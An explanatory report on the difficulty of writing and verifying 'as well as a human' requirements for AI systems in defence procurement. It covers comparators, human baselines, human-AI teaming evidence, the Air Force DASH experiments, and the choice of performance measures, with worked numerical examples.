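# Why "as good as a human" is hard to write and verify as a requirement for AI systems

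## What is a comparative requirement, and why do buyers write one?

A comparative requirement sets a system's performance relative to something else, such as a person, a crew or an older machine, rather than as a fixed number. An example is "The system shall detect targets as well as humans", as opposed to "The system shall detect 90 per cent of targets". These requirements come up wherever a buyer wants artificial intelligence (AI) to take over work that people do now. They sound sensible, but it is hard to decide whether a system on the test range has met one.

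The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being developed, to find and fix its faults. It gives two examples of comparative requirements, "detects targets as well as humans" and "maneuvers as well as a legacy system", and calls such requirements difficult to establish because readers can interpret them in several ways. They could mean that the machine must match people at their peak or on average, that it must perform badly less often, or that it must beat the best human or only the average one.

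In the department's view, AI makes the comparison harder on both sides. The human baseline (measured human performance on a stated task under stated conditions) is ill-defined, and it varies especially widely for the sort of task that buyers hand to AI. A trained model does not get tired or bored, but a small change in its surroundings, such as a little haze or a new camera angle, can change its output a good deal. These two problems need different tests, since testing fifty more human observers would make the human figure more reliable but would not show the buyer how haze affects the model. The passage cites no measurements for either point, and its claim about human baselines seems too sweeping for jobs in which the armed forces already qualify people against a written standard.

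The department does not forbid comparisons either. In the webinar *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), two researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, presented the guidebook to testers and called comparative requirements on AI that performs human-like tasks "problematic." This warns the people who write requirements but leaves them to work out what a sound comparison would look like.

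### What a requirement has to do

Middleton (2021) points out in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* that the US military has no single definition of "requirement". The report, written for the STAT Center of Excellence, a defence centre that helps programmes design rigorous tests, defines a requirement as a written statement of the technical needs for one specific system. Requirements come in two forms. Government stakeholders write a capability requirement, which describes the outcomes and effects they need. The government or the developer then uses it to derive a performance specification, which goes into the contract and adds the functions, the environment, the interfaces and the criteria for checking them.

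A performance specification states the required results and the criteria for verifying compliance, and leaves the method to the supplier. In the Defense Standardization Program's example, a specification for an engine may name the fuel the engine has to run on, because fuel is an interface with the rest of the world, but may not name the metal of its parts. The requirement "as well as humans" names a result and leaves the engineering open, but it gives no criteria for verifying compliance.

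Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. The Defense Standardization Program's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* describes several ways to do this. Analysis relies on models and calculation, demonstration means operating the item in specific scenarios, and examination (which many documents call inspection) means looking at the item or gauging it, usually without damaging it. Middleton adds testing. A comparison with people has to be verified through trials that include people, because examination can't establish that a machine sees as well as a soldier, and analysis would need a credible model of the soldier as well as of the machine.

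An acceptance criterion is the rule that decides whether a delivered system passes or fails. NASA's handbook entry on acceptance criteria, *SWE-034*, calls for the developer and customer to agree on them at the outset, and for the final version to go into the contract's statement of work when NASA is buying the software. At the acceptance test, the team compares the actual results with the expected ones, and the product passes if they match or fall within a tolerance both sides agreed on beforehand. The expected result for a fixed requirement is written down before the test begins, but for a comparative requirement it is a human score that somebody still has to collect and that has its own error.

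US defence requirements also usually carry two values, a threshold and an objective. *Define Requirements*, a Defense Department guide for programme offices, defines the threshold as the minimum acceptable value that, in the user's judgement, the mission needs. The objective is the desired value, which the Department defines as the point past which further gains are not worth the money. In a sample requirement from *Requirements Rationale Guidance 3.0*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), an attack aircraft must hold a two-way data link with an unmanned aircraft at no less than 50 km (threshold), with 100 km as the objective. The most important measures, called key performance parameters, must take this form, and Middleton notes that they must also be measurable and testable. "As well as humans" gives only one value and doesn't specify whether it is the threshold or the objective.

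### The phrase against the eight characteristics

Middleton collected eight characteristics of an effective requirement from NASA, Defense Department and IBM guidance. A requirement should be specific, verifiable, clear and concise, accurate, feasible and realistic, necessary, consistent and not redundant, and explicit. "Detects targets as well as humans" does badly on this list, though worse on some characteristics than others.

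Necessity is the criterion the phrase meets best. A requirement is necessary if leaving it out would create a deficiency that affects some higher-level need, and a surveillance system that cannot detect targets is plainly deficient. But the mission may call for better detection than people can manage, or for less than the *human* level. The phrase is also concise, at six words. It is only half specific, because it concerns a single capability, as it should, but gives no definitive basis for acceptance or rejection.

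The phrase fails outright on clarity, accuracy, explicitness and verifiability. A clear requirement means the same thing to every reader, but the department's questions about peak, average and best performance show that this one has several interpretations. An accurate requirement describes the need without further information and gives tolerances in the correct units. This one has no tolerance or unit, and detecting "well" could mean a share of targets found, a range in metres or the seconds before the first report. An explicit requirement states the conditions under which it applies, but the phrase does not distinguish noon in the desert from a wet night in a city. The phrase is not verifiable as written because a test team would have to choose the people, the scenes and the score. The team would then be writing the requirement itself, and a contractor whose system failed could fairly object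 that it would have passed with a different choice of people.

The text gives no basis for judging the two remaining characteristics, feasibility and consistency. Feasibility means that engineers can achieve the requirement within limits of cost, schedule, law, ethics, security and safety. The phrase covers both matching recruits in their first week, which may be easy, and matching veteran scouts, which may be infeasible. Consistency means that the requirement does not conflict with others in the same document. Suppose another requirement caps false reports at one an hour, but the people in the comparison find as many targets as they do because they report anything doubtful. Meeting one requirement then makes it harder to meet the other, and no one will know this before the trial.

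Middleton allows some looseness at the higher level. A capability requirement to detect 95 per cent of expected threats for the next ten years is neither fully specific nor fully explicit, but it may still work if another document defines the expected threats. The performance specification must list the exact threats and their parameters, because the contractor is accountable for meeting it. "As well as humans" is harder to defend as a statement of intent for others to complete, because it lacks a number as well as a list. The serious harm comes when the phrase is copied unchanged into the contract.

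### Why buyers compare anyway

It would be easy to put all this down to careless drafting, but buyers have reasons, and some of them are good.

The strongest reason concerns judgement that nobody ever wrote down. Middleton observes that designers of weapons and vehicles always assumed a soldier, sailor or pilot at the controls. Requirements covered speed, range and firepower, and the person supplied the tactics. Without that person, the judgement has to be built into the machine, so the buyer has to specify it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published by the same office seven months after the AI guidebook, makes a related point about the concept of operations, which describes how forces will use a system. People who write these descriptions traditionally leave out many assumptions because human readers can infer them.

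The department's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without touching anything else in its workspace. Engineers may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. Or they may refer to a list of objects to avoid, which cannot include everything that might turn up. A human assistant would not need these instructions. The department also describes the opposite mistake, in which engineers remove all but the highest-level requirements for autonomous behaviour because they consider the rest untestable, leaving the designer with too little to work from. "As well as a human" is the sort of requirement that remains. It is useful because it covers all the judgement expected of a person without anyone having to write it down, but it gives a tester nothing to measure.

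The comparison can also constrain a system unnecessarily. In the same guidebook, the department warns that stakeholders often fail to notice that they are imposing assumptions from existing practice about *how* to do a task, when an efficient machine might do it quite differently. Requiring a vehicle to arrive as safely as a human driver would, rather than to drive like one, avoids this problem.

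Another reason is that the available measures were designed for people. Engineers have long measured systems by physical quantities such as weight, speed, range and explosive force. Middleton finds no historical measures of how well a system perceives, reasons, decides, plans or coordinates, only measures that people developed for judging other people. A buyer who wants to specify good perception therefore uses the closest human qualification test. The Department of Defense suggests this approach in its autonomy guidebook, with established training and proficiency standards as the baseline that autonomous systems should meet or exceed.

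The September advice is compatible with the February passage on ill-defined human baselines, although the two seem to conflict. The February passage objects to comparisons with an unspecified human, while the September advice starts from an existing written standard. The advice therefore depends largely on whether the job has such a standard. The department concedes that it may not, or that the standard may not apply to a machine. It adds that some human standards need an expert to interpret them, which makes them less consistent. Tests designed for people can also leave out abilities that every candidate has. A driving test does not check whether the candidate can recognise a bus in the rain, so a machine could pass every item without being able to do so.

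Technical measures of machine performance exist, but buyers find them hard to use. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, one of whom had more than twenty years of experience and said that customers do not understand the performance measures. Four interviews are thin evidence about customers in general, but another interviewee described a trap that can be shown by arithmetic and applies directly to target detection. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 images contain a target. A human observer finds 80 of the targets and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 900 empty images, and so judges 890 images correctly, an accuracy of 89 per cent. A machine that never reports a target judges all 900 empty images correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. The machine has the higher accuracy, but its recall, the share of real targets found, is zero,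 while the human's is 80 per cent. A buyer who senses such traps may well feel safer with "as well as a human", but whoever writes the test must still choose a measure.

Buyers also write comparative requirements because they seem easier to defend in a meeting. The operational test office's sample requirements come with a written rationale, and a buyer who sets a fixed number may be asked why it is 90 and not 85. "No worse than what we have now" seems to need no further explanation. A comparison also has a technical advantage. If people and the machine face the same scenes on the same foggy day, the fog lowers both scores, while a fixed number doesn't adjust for the weather. But the argument assumes that someone has measured current performance. It also confuses current performance with need. If crews today miss too many mines, a machine that misses as many meets the requirement without solving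 the problem.

### The seven parts of a complete comparison

To make a comparative requirement precise enough to test, the buyer has to specify seven things: the task, the comparator (the person, group, team or older system the AI is compared with), the operating conditions, the measure, the margin, the confidence level and the judge. The table compares a requirement that lacks these details with a completed version, in which all the values are invented.

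| To be fixed | "The system shall detect targets as well as humans" | A completed version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Partly there: detection, of unspecified targets | Find and mark armoured vehicles in video from a mast camera |
| Comparator | Partly there: "humans" | The median score of 20 qualified vehicle commanders, each working alone |
| Operating conditions | Missing | Daylight and dusk, open country, 500 to 2,000 metres; same video and time limit for people and machine |
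| Measure | Missing | Share of vehicles found, with no more than one false report per ten minutes of video |
| Margin | Missing | No more than 5 percentage points below the comparator |
| Confidence level | Missing | 95 per cent, one-sided |
| Judge | Missing | A government test team, scoring against surveyed vehicle positions |

The bare sentence omits five of the seven and only outlines the other two. The department's other example, "maneuvers as well as a legacy system", is somewhat better because the older system is a specific vehicle that testers can drive over the same course on the same afternoon. It still lacks a measure, a margin and the rest.

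The margin and the confidence level are probably the least familiar entries. No test can show that two performances are exactly equal, so the buyer has to state the largest shortfall that still counts as "as good as"; statisticians call this the non-inferiority margin. The confidence level limits the risk of a system passing by luck. At a one-sided 95 per cent, a system whose true shortfall is as large as the margin would pass at most about one time in twenty. The list omits the number of trials because it follows from the other items once the buyer has some idea of how much the scores vary. The judge matters because someone has to supply the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct in scoring. Surveyed vehicle positions make that easy here, but many tasks that buyers want AI to do have nothing comparable.

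A fixed requirement, such as the 50 km data link, needs most of these entries too. A comparative requirement adds the comparator and its margin, and the two parties to a contract have the most room to disagree about those. If the buyer leaves them blank, someone else will fill them in, quite possibly after seeing from the first results which choice would let the system pass.

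## Which human, or which human-machine team, is the standard?

People in the same job differ a good deal in how well they do it, so the choice of comparator can decide whether a machine passes. Suppose ten operators watch the same recordings from a surveillance camera and find 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 94 per cent of the targets. A machine that finds 83 per cent beats their mean (80) and median (81), so its supplier can truthfully advertise that it outperforms the average operator. But four of the ten operators already do better than the machine, the best of them by 11 points.

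The buyer has options besides these individual scores. The table adds a pass mark, a crew, a software tool and a night shift, all with invented figures.

| Comparator | Targets found | Machine, at 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten operators | 94% | 11 points worse |
| Median of the ten | 81% | 2 points better |
| Mean of the ten | 80% | 3 points better |
| Minimally qualified operator, at a pass mark of 70% | 70% | 13 points better |
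| Two average operators who miss targets independently | 96% | 13 points worse |
| Average operator with software that flags movement | 86% | 3 points worse |
| Current practice: one operator on a night shift who also answers the radio | 72% | 11 points better |

### The case for each comparator

The best operator found 94 per cent of the targets in those recordings, which shows that at least that many could be found. A high standard also makes sense because a unit that installs the same machine at every post will tend to miss the same kinds of target everywhere, whereas ten operators have different weaknesses. But the best operator is a poor acceptance criterion, because the top score depends on how many people the test team recruits. The best of fifty will usually beat the best of ten, even if the workforce is no better. The top scorer was probably also lucky, and would tend to do worse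 on a second set of recordings.

A commander who doesn't know which of the ten will be on duty should expect about 80 per cent, so the average is a fair comparator for a machine that replaces all ten. The requirement still has to specify the mean or the median, because a machine at 80.5 per cent would exceed the mean but fall short of the median.

The argument for using the minimally qualified operator as the standard is that the organisation already trusts this person to do the job alone. If it lets someone who scores 70 per cent stand watch, it needs a reason to refuse a machine that scores 83 per cent. Vehicle regulations use a similar standard, the "competent and careful" driver, and the armed forces have written proficiency standards for many jobs. But a qualifying test measures performance only on the day the operator takes it, and one of the ten operators has since slipped to 62 per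 cent.

Crews do many of the tasks that buyers describe as if one person did them. Two people who each find 80 per cent of the targets, and whose misses are independent, together miss 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent. On the same assumption, even the two weakest operators would find 88.6 per cent between them and beat the machine. Real misses are rarely independent, because some targets, such as a vehicle under a camouflage net, are hard for everyone to see. If the weaker of those two operators finds nothing that the stronger one missed, the pair finds only the stronger one's 70 per cent. The buyer therefore has to measure real crews and count their false alarms too. Two operators who each raise an alarm on 10 per cent of empty scenes could together raise one on as many as 20 per cent.

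The real alternative to buying an AI system is often a person with tools. If cheap software that flags movement would lift the average operator to 86 per cent, a machine at 83 per cent is a poor buy, even though it beats the same operator unaided. Using current practice as the standard would also take into account staffing gaps, tiredness and the radio.

For most purchases, current practice seems the right starting point, because the buyer is choosing between the machine and whatever would happen without it. The buyer should also compare the machine with the best alternative tool it could buy and with the minimum performance the mission needs, since current practice may not be good enough. Current practice is the most awkward comparator to measure, because someone has to observe operators at their posts, including in the middle of the night, and find out how many targets they miss, which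 requires knowing how many there were.

### How to measure a human baseline, and what distorts it

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers advice, mostly from experimental psychology, on measuring people for comparison with algorithms. It recommends giving people and the algorithm the same trials, or trials matched as closely as possible, and running a small pilot to check that participants understand the task. It also advises researchers to recruit enough people with the right level of experience, keep members of the research team out of the sample, and show the trials in random order. Results should include how much people varied as well as their average performance.

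Researchers have often skipped these steps. Cowley and colleagues point to a paper's claim of surpassing human performance at classifying images, which was based on a single human annotator. They also found that some of the papers behind the human scores for SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, omit the number of participants or how much they varied.

The ten operators show how unreliable a single annotator is as a standard. A test team that picks one at random has a six in ten chance of finding the machine better, and will otherwise find it worse. If the team picks five, the machine fails in 44 of the 252 possible groups (about one in six), because the group's mean is above the machine's 83. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the unit chooses whom to send. The five best operators average 87.2 per cent and the five weakest 72.8. Even a sensible-looking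 exclusion rule can reverse the result. If the test team drops everyone who scored 70 or below as barely qualified, the remaining eight average 83.5 and the machine loses by half a point.

Training is harder to get right, because a scientist and a buyer want participants with different experience. Cowley and colleagues accepted only people who had never taken part in their laboratory's tasks, so that nobody had seen the images before. A buyer wants people who know the job and have practised on the test equipment. An experienced operator who spends the first hour learning an unfamiliar screen will score badly for reasons unrelated to finding targets.

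A valid human baseline also requires participants to try. Cowley and colleagues paid about $15 an hour and used 10 per cent of the trials for very easy items and attention checks, which let them identify people who were clicking at random. Soldiers in an acceptance test earn nothing extra for finding one more vehicle, and they may suspect that the machine is meant to replace them. That suspicion could make them try harder than usual or hardly try at all, and either would distort the baseline.

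Time limits and fatigue raise a similar problem. Algorithms don't tire, so Cowley and colleagues kept their sessions short enough that tiredness would not lower the human scores. That suited their study of how people learn from few examples. In a test for a surveillance post, short sessions would overstate human performance, because real shifts last for hours. Cowley and colleagues make an exception when fatigue is itself of interest. The buyer's test should include the fatigue that comes with the job without adding more, for example through a four-hour briefing beforehand. The buyer should also base any time limit on the mission rather than on how long the test range is hired for.

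The human and the machine rarely have the same information. People bring experience that an algorithm lacks, so Cowley and colleagues used meaningless computer-generated objects. People also forget, so the researchers showed them blurred reminders of the objects they had studied. In a field comparison, removing human knowledge would make the test less realistic. An operator at a post may know that a friendly convoy is due at dusk, and a test made of short, shuffled clips takes that knowledge away. The machine may receive range data that the operator's screen doesn't show.

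In their trial, whether people or the algorithm scored higher depended on the test items. The researchers analysed results from 134 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. Participants studied five examples of each of five classes of object, then a single example of a new class, and then sorted further objects into the classes. On hard objects from the familiar classes, the algorithm was right 79.6 per cent of the time and people 71.9 per cent. On easy ones, people were slightly ahead, at 94.6 per cent against 92.7. On the new class, people did about as well as before, at 95.8 per cent on easy objects and 70.4 on hard ones, while the algorithm fell to 54.4 and 36.7.

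With equal numbers of easy and hard objects, the algorithm scores about 3 points higher than people on the familiar classes and almost 38 points lower on the new one. It therefore matches people overall only if objects from the new class make up no more than about 7 per cent of the test. The algorithm was a simple baseline from 2022, and its scores don't show how well current systems would do, but the same arithmetic applies to any machine whose strengths differ from those of the people it is compared with.

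A buyer who relies on someone else's human baseline can at least ask how they produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, calls on developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources available to participants and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. The reports covered many of the standard's items inconsistently, and a few items appeared in none of them. Most of these items are easy to write into a contract.

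### Comparing skilled people with models that keep improving

To compare AI models with people, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, often 50 per cent. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and METR paid people extra for speed or success.

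METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI systems with professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who had about five years' relevant experience on average and no background knowledge of the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the code. An employer who wants to replace a contractor can use that figure more or less as it stands, but it is the wrong standard for replacing the engineer who wrote the system, who might finish the same task in twenty minutes.

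In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for measuring human times could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. At a factor of 1.25, a ten-hour horizon could become eight hours or twelve and a half. Top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the people METR hired. Human times also depend on how failed attempts are counted. Suppose three of five people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after six. The median of those who finished is three hours. If the two failures count as "more than six hours", the median of all five is four. METR left failed attempts out of its estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and it acknowledges that including them in this way would increase the estimated task times.

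Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. If METR treats every model the same way, an error in the human times largely cancels out when it compares this year's model with last year's. But the error still affects any claim that a model matches a person, which is the claim a buyer wants to test.

Human baselines have become harder to establish as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If models catch up with the people in a baseline, evaluators need more skilled people or longer tasks to tell strong models apart, and paying experts for days at a time is expensive. According to Newsroom America's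 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. An estimate may be the only practical choice for tasks that long, but it is weaker evidence of how long people take than a measured time.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, which models still do less well than coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An engineer's job includes both writing code and deciding what code to write, and a buyer could find that a model keeps up with skilled engineers at the first but trails them at the second.

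Skilled engineers now use AI in their own work, so a baseline of unaided engineers describes a way of working that is disappearing. If a contract instead names "a person with tools" as the standard, it needs to list the tools and their versions. Otherwise, the standard the supplier must meet will rise with every new release until delivery.

### When a team is the standard

In many purchases the machine will work alongside a person, so the buyer can compare the results of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, called for a system that could test all three. As Peck reported, the unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted to know whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". They asked for common test software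 that would work with any contractor's AI, let human experts assess workload and usability as well as mission performance, and simulate stress and failing networks under repeatable conditions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two standards for a human-machine team. In *human augmentation*, the team does better than the person alone. In *human-AI synergy*, it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a much stricter standard than "as well as a human". They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team, and found 106 in 74 papers, with 370 separate comparisons.

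On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measure the differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The gain over people alone was 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The ten operators' scores have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so for them the gain would be about 6 points and the shortfall about 2.

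The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the human-AI team beat both, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI again 73 and the team 90. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

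The hotel-review team would pass a requirement to do "as well as a human" by 14 points, but the buyer would get better results from the machine alone. When law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, it is reasonable to compare the team with the person alone. Otherwise the buyer should also test the machine alone, to find out whether the team does worse than the machine.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, since the search for studies ended in mid-2023, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online pieceworkers. Results also varied greatly between studies. Teams did worse at choosing between fixed options, with a loss of 0.27, than at creating something such as a text or an image, where there was a gain of 0.19 that could have been chance. The evidence is mostly about one kind of team, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems the person made the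 final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned set parts of the work to the person and the AI beforehand.

Later work suggests that many of these teams were also beginners. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 studies to see what chance people had to learn. Participants typically had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Synergy was about 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its output, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those ten may explain the difference.

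Berger and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, since a person can hardly learn when to trust a machine without finding out when it was wrong. The team should therefore practise together before an acceptance test, with about as much feedback as it will get in service. That amount depends on the task, since a mine-clearing crew soon learns what the detector missed, while a surveillance crew may never find out about a vehicle it missed.

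How a human and an AI divide the work can matter as much as how good either one is. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. The simulated AI classified the drone's footage quickly but inconsistently across terrains, while the simulated human was slower but more consistent. They then tried several ways of dividing the work. In one, the human had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could override the human when it was more confident. In a third, the human and the AI split the terrain between them.

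Some teams' results fell outside the range between the human-only and AI-only results. Changing only the human's role changed the results significantly, even though the technical performance stayed the same. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with others. The simulation can't show which arrangement would work best with soldiers, because its "human" was a set of rules about trust and caution. But it does show that "a human-machine team" is too vague to serve as a comparator, so the requirement has to state who classifies, who decides and who can overrule whom.

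### What the Air Force's DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has run some of the most publicised comparisons of military staff with and without AI. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) bring software developers and battle managers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Each sprint in 2025 dealt with one part of their work.

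The first took place in spring 2025 and concerned the choice of possible actions against something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. The officer in charge said that the teams' average decision time fell seven-fold. This compares people with and without AI, but everyone did the unaided run first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Henley mentions no group that did both runs unaided. The other headline figures, such as three times as many valid solutions, describe the software's output, not the team's decisions.

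In the second sprint, in July, the software matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes a final comparison of human-only and human-machine performance, but its results again mostly describe the machines, which made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

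Other accounts of the same event are hard to reconcile with these figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, puts the speed gain at sixteen-fold. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalls that the algorithm took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. He also recalls the algorithm producing ten options and the operators three, far below a factor of 30. The officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the event, but a buyer could not take a baseline from these numbers.

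Some of the options were also unusable. Claude gave the example of a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a target under cloud. Ohlund said that the software's error rate was similar to people's, and that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid before a fix that would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 recommendations would include 1,800 bad ones, and the eight seconds don't include the time somebody would need to find them. If an operator needed one minute to check each of ten options, the team would take just over ten minutes, compared with the operators' 16, and the speed advantage would fall from 120-fold to about 1.6-fold.

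Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third sprint, in September 2025, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that AI systems could generate plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. The two percentages compare the best of several machines with typical people, much like comparing the operator who scored 94 per cent with the average of the other side. Henley doesn't give the tools' average, the best human crew's score, or any score for people and tools working together.

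The conditions also favoured the machines, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. The human planners did not have this help and often forgot what they had read. Some of this is fair, since a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read. But the 48 per cent comes from people working outside their normal training, so it is a poor estimate of how a practised joint staff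 would do. Generating plans is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

The Air Force has continued the series. After a larger event in May 2026 that combined several tools, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and early trends again showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a more recent sprint that put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected workload data.

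The sprints were meant to develop software quickly, and they seem to have done that well. A buyer who wanted an acceptance test could keep the scenarios but change the experimental design. Half the crews would start with the tools and half without, then swap. The tools would also run alone on the same problems. The clock would stop when a commander had an approved plan, and every crew would get the cleaned-up briefing.

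## Does "as well as" refer to average, best or worst performance?

A machine and a group of people can have the same average score but differ on most other measures. Suppose a surveillance post has clear weather in 80 per cent of cases and fog in the other 20 per cent. The machine finds 99 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 44 per cent in fog, while people find 90 per cent and 80 per cent. Both averages are 88 per cent (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 44 for the machine and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 for people). The table compares these invented results on other measures.

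| Summary | Machine | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, fog in 20% of cases | 88% | 88% | Equal |
| Average, fog in 10% of cases | 93.5% | 89% | Machine 4.5 points better |
| Average, fog in 50% of cases | 71.5% | 85% | People 13.5 points better |
| Best condition (clear weather) | 99% | 90% | Machine 9 points better |
| Worst condition (fog) | 44% | 80% | People 36 points better |
| Spread between conditions | 55 points | 10 points | People steadier |

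The machine leads by 9 points in clear weather and trails by 36 in fog, so their average scores are equal only if fog makes up a fifth of the cases. With a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, the machine would pass with fog in up to about 31 per cent of cases. Whoever picks the test days can therefore decide the result by choosing how many are foggy. To prevent this, the requirement should fix the share of each condition in advance, preferably from weather records for the place where the system will serve. The test team should also report a separate score for each condition, so that a unit in a foggier place can work out its own average.

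The right measure depends on the job. An average suits work in which good days make up for bad ones, such as searching a backlog of old photographs. Performance in the worst condition matters more at a guard post, where a single missed vehicle may cause all the damage. Peak performance shows engineers what a design can do in ideal conditions, but it is a poor basis for acceptance because a supplier can usually arrange those conditions for the demonstration. The spread across conditions matters for planning. A commander who expects 88 per cent will be 8 points out in fog with people and 44 points out with the machine. Small changes in the input can also make a machine's score swing within a single condition.

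Average times can mislead in the same way. If an observer always reports after 10 seconds, and a machine takes 5 seconds in 19 cases out of 20 and 105 seconds in the other, both average 10 seconds. But if the guards need a report within 30 seconds to close a gate, the machine is late in one case out of 20, while the observer is always on time. The simplest remedy is to set a deadline and count a late report as a miss. This also gives people and the machine the same choice between looking longer and answering sooner.

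A plain count of errors gives every error the same weight. Suppose people and the machine each misidentify 120 vehicles in 1,000. People confuse one truck with another 118 times and label an ambulance as a military vehicle twice. The machine makes 110 truck errors and 10 ambulance errors. If an ambulance error counts 100 times as much as a truck error, the weighted total is 318 for people and 1,110 for the machine, about three and a half times as high. The factor of 100 is a judgement about harm, and the buyer has to make it before seeing the scores.

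### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Many detectors give each scene a score and report a target when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the scores for empty scenes and for scenes with a target follow two bell curves of the same width, with their centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a target, at two thresholds: one and two standard deviations above the centre of the empty-scene curve.

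| Threshold | Targets found, of 100 | False alarms, in 900 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation) | 93 | 143 |
| High (two standard deviations) | 69 | 20 |

The two rows describe the same detector at two points on one curve. If a machine finds 93 per cent of targets and people find 69 per cent, the machine may just report targets more readily, without being any better at telling them from the background. A fair test either compares detection rates at the same false-alarm rate or traces the whole curve for both machine and people. Testers can trace a curve for people by asking them how sure they are of each report.

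The low threshold avoids 24 misses but adds 123 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more harm than about five false alarms.

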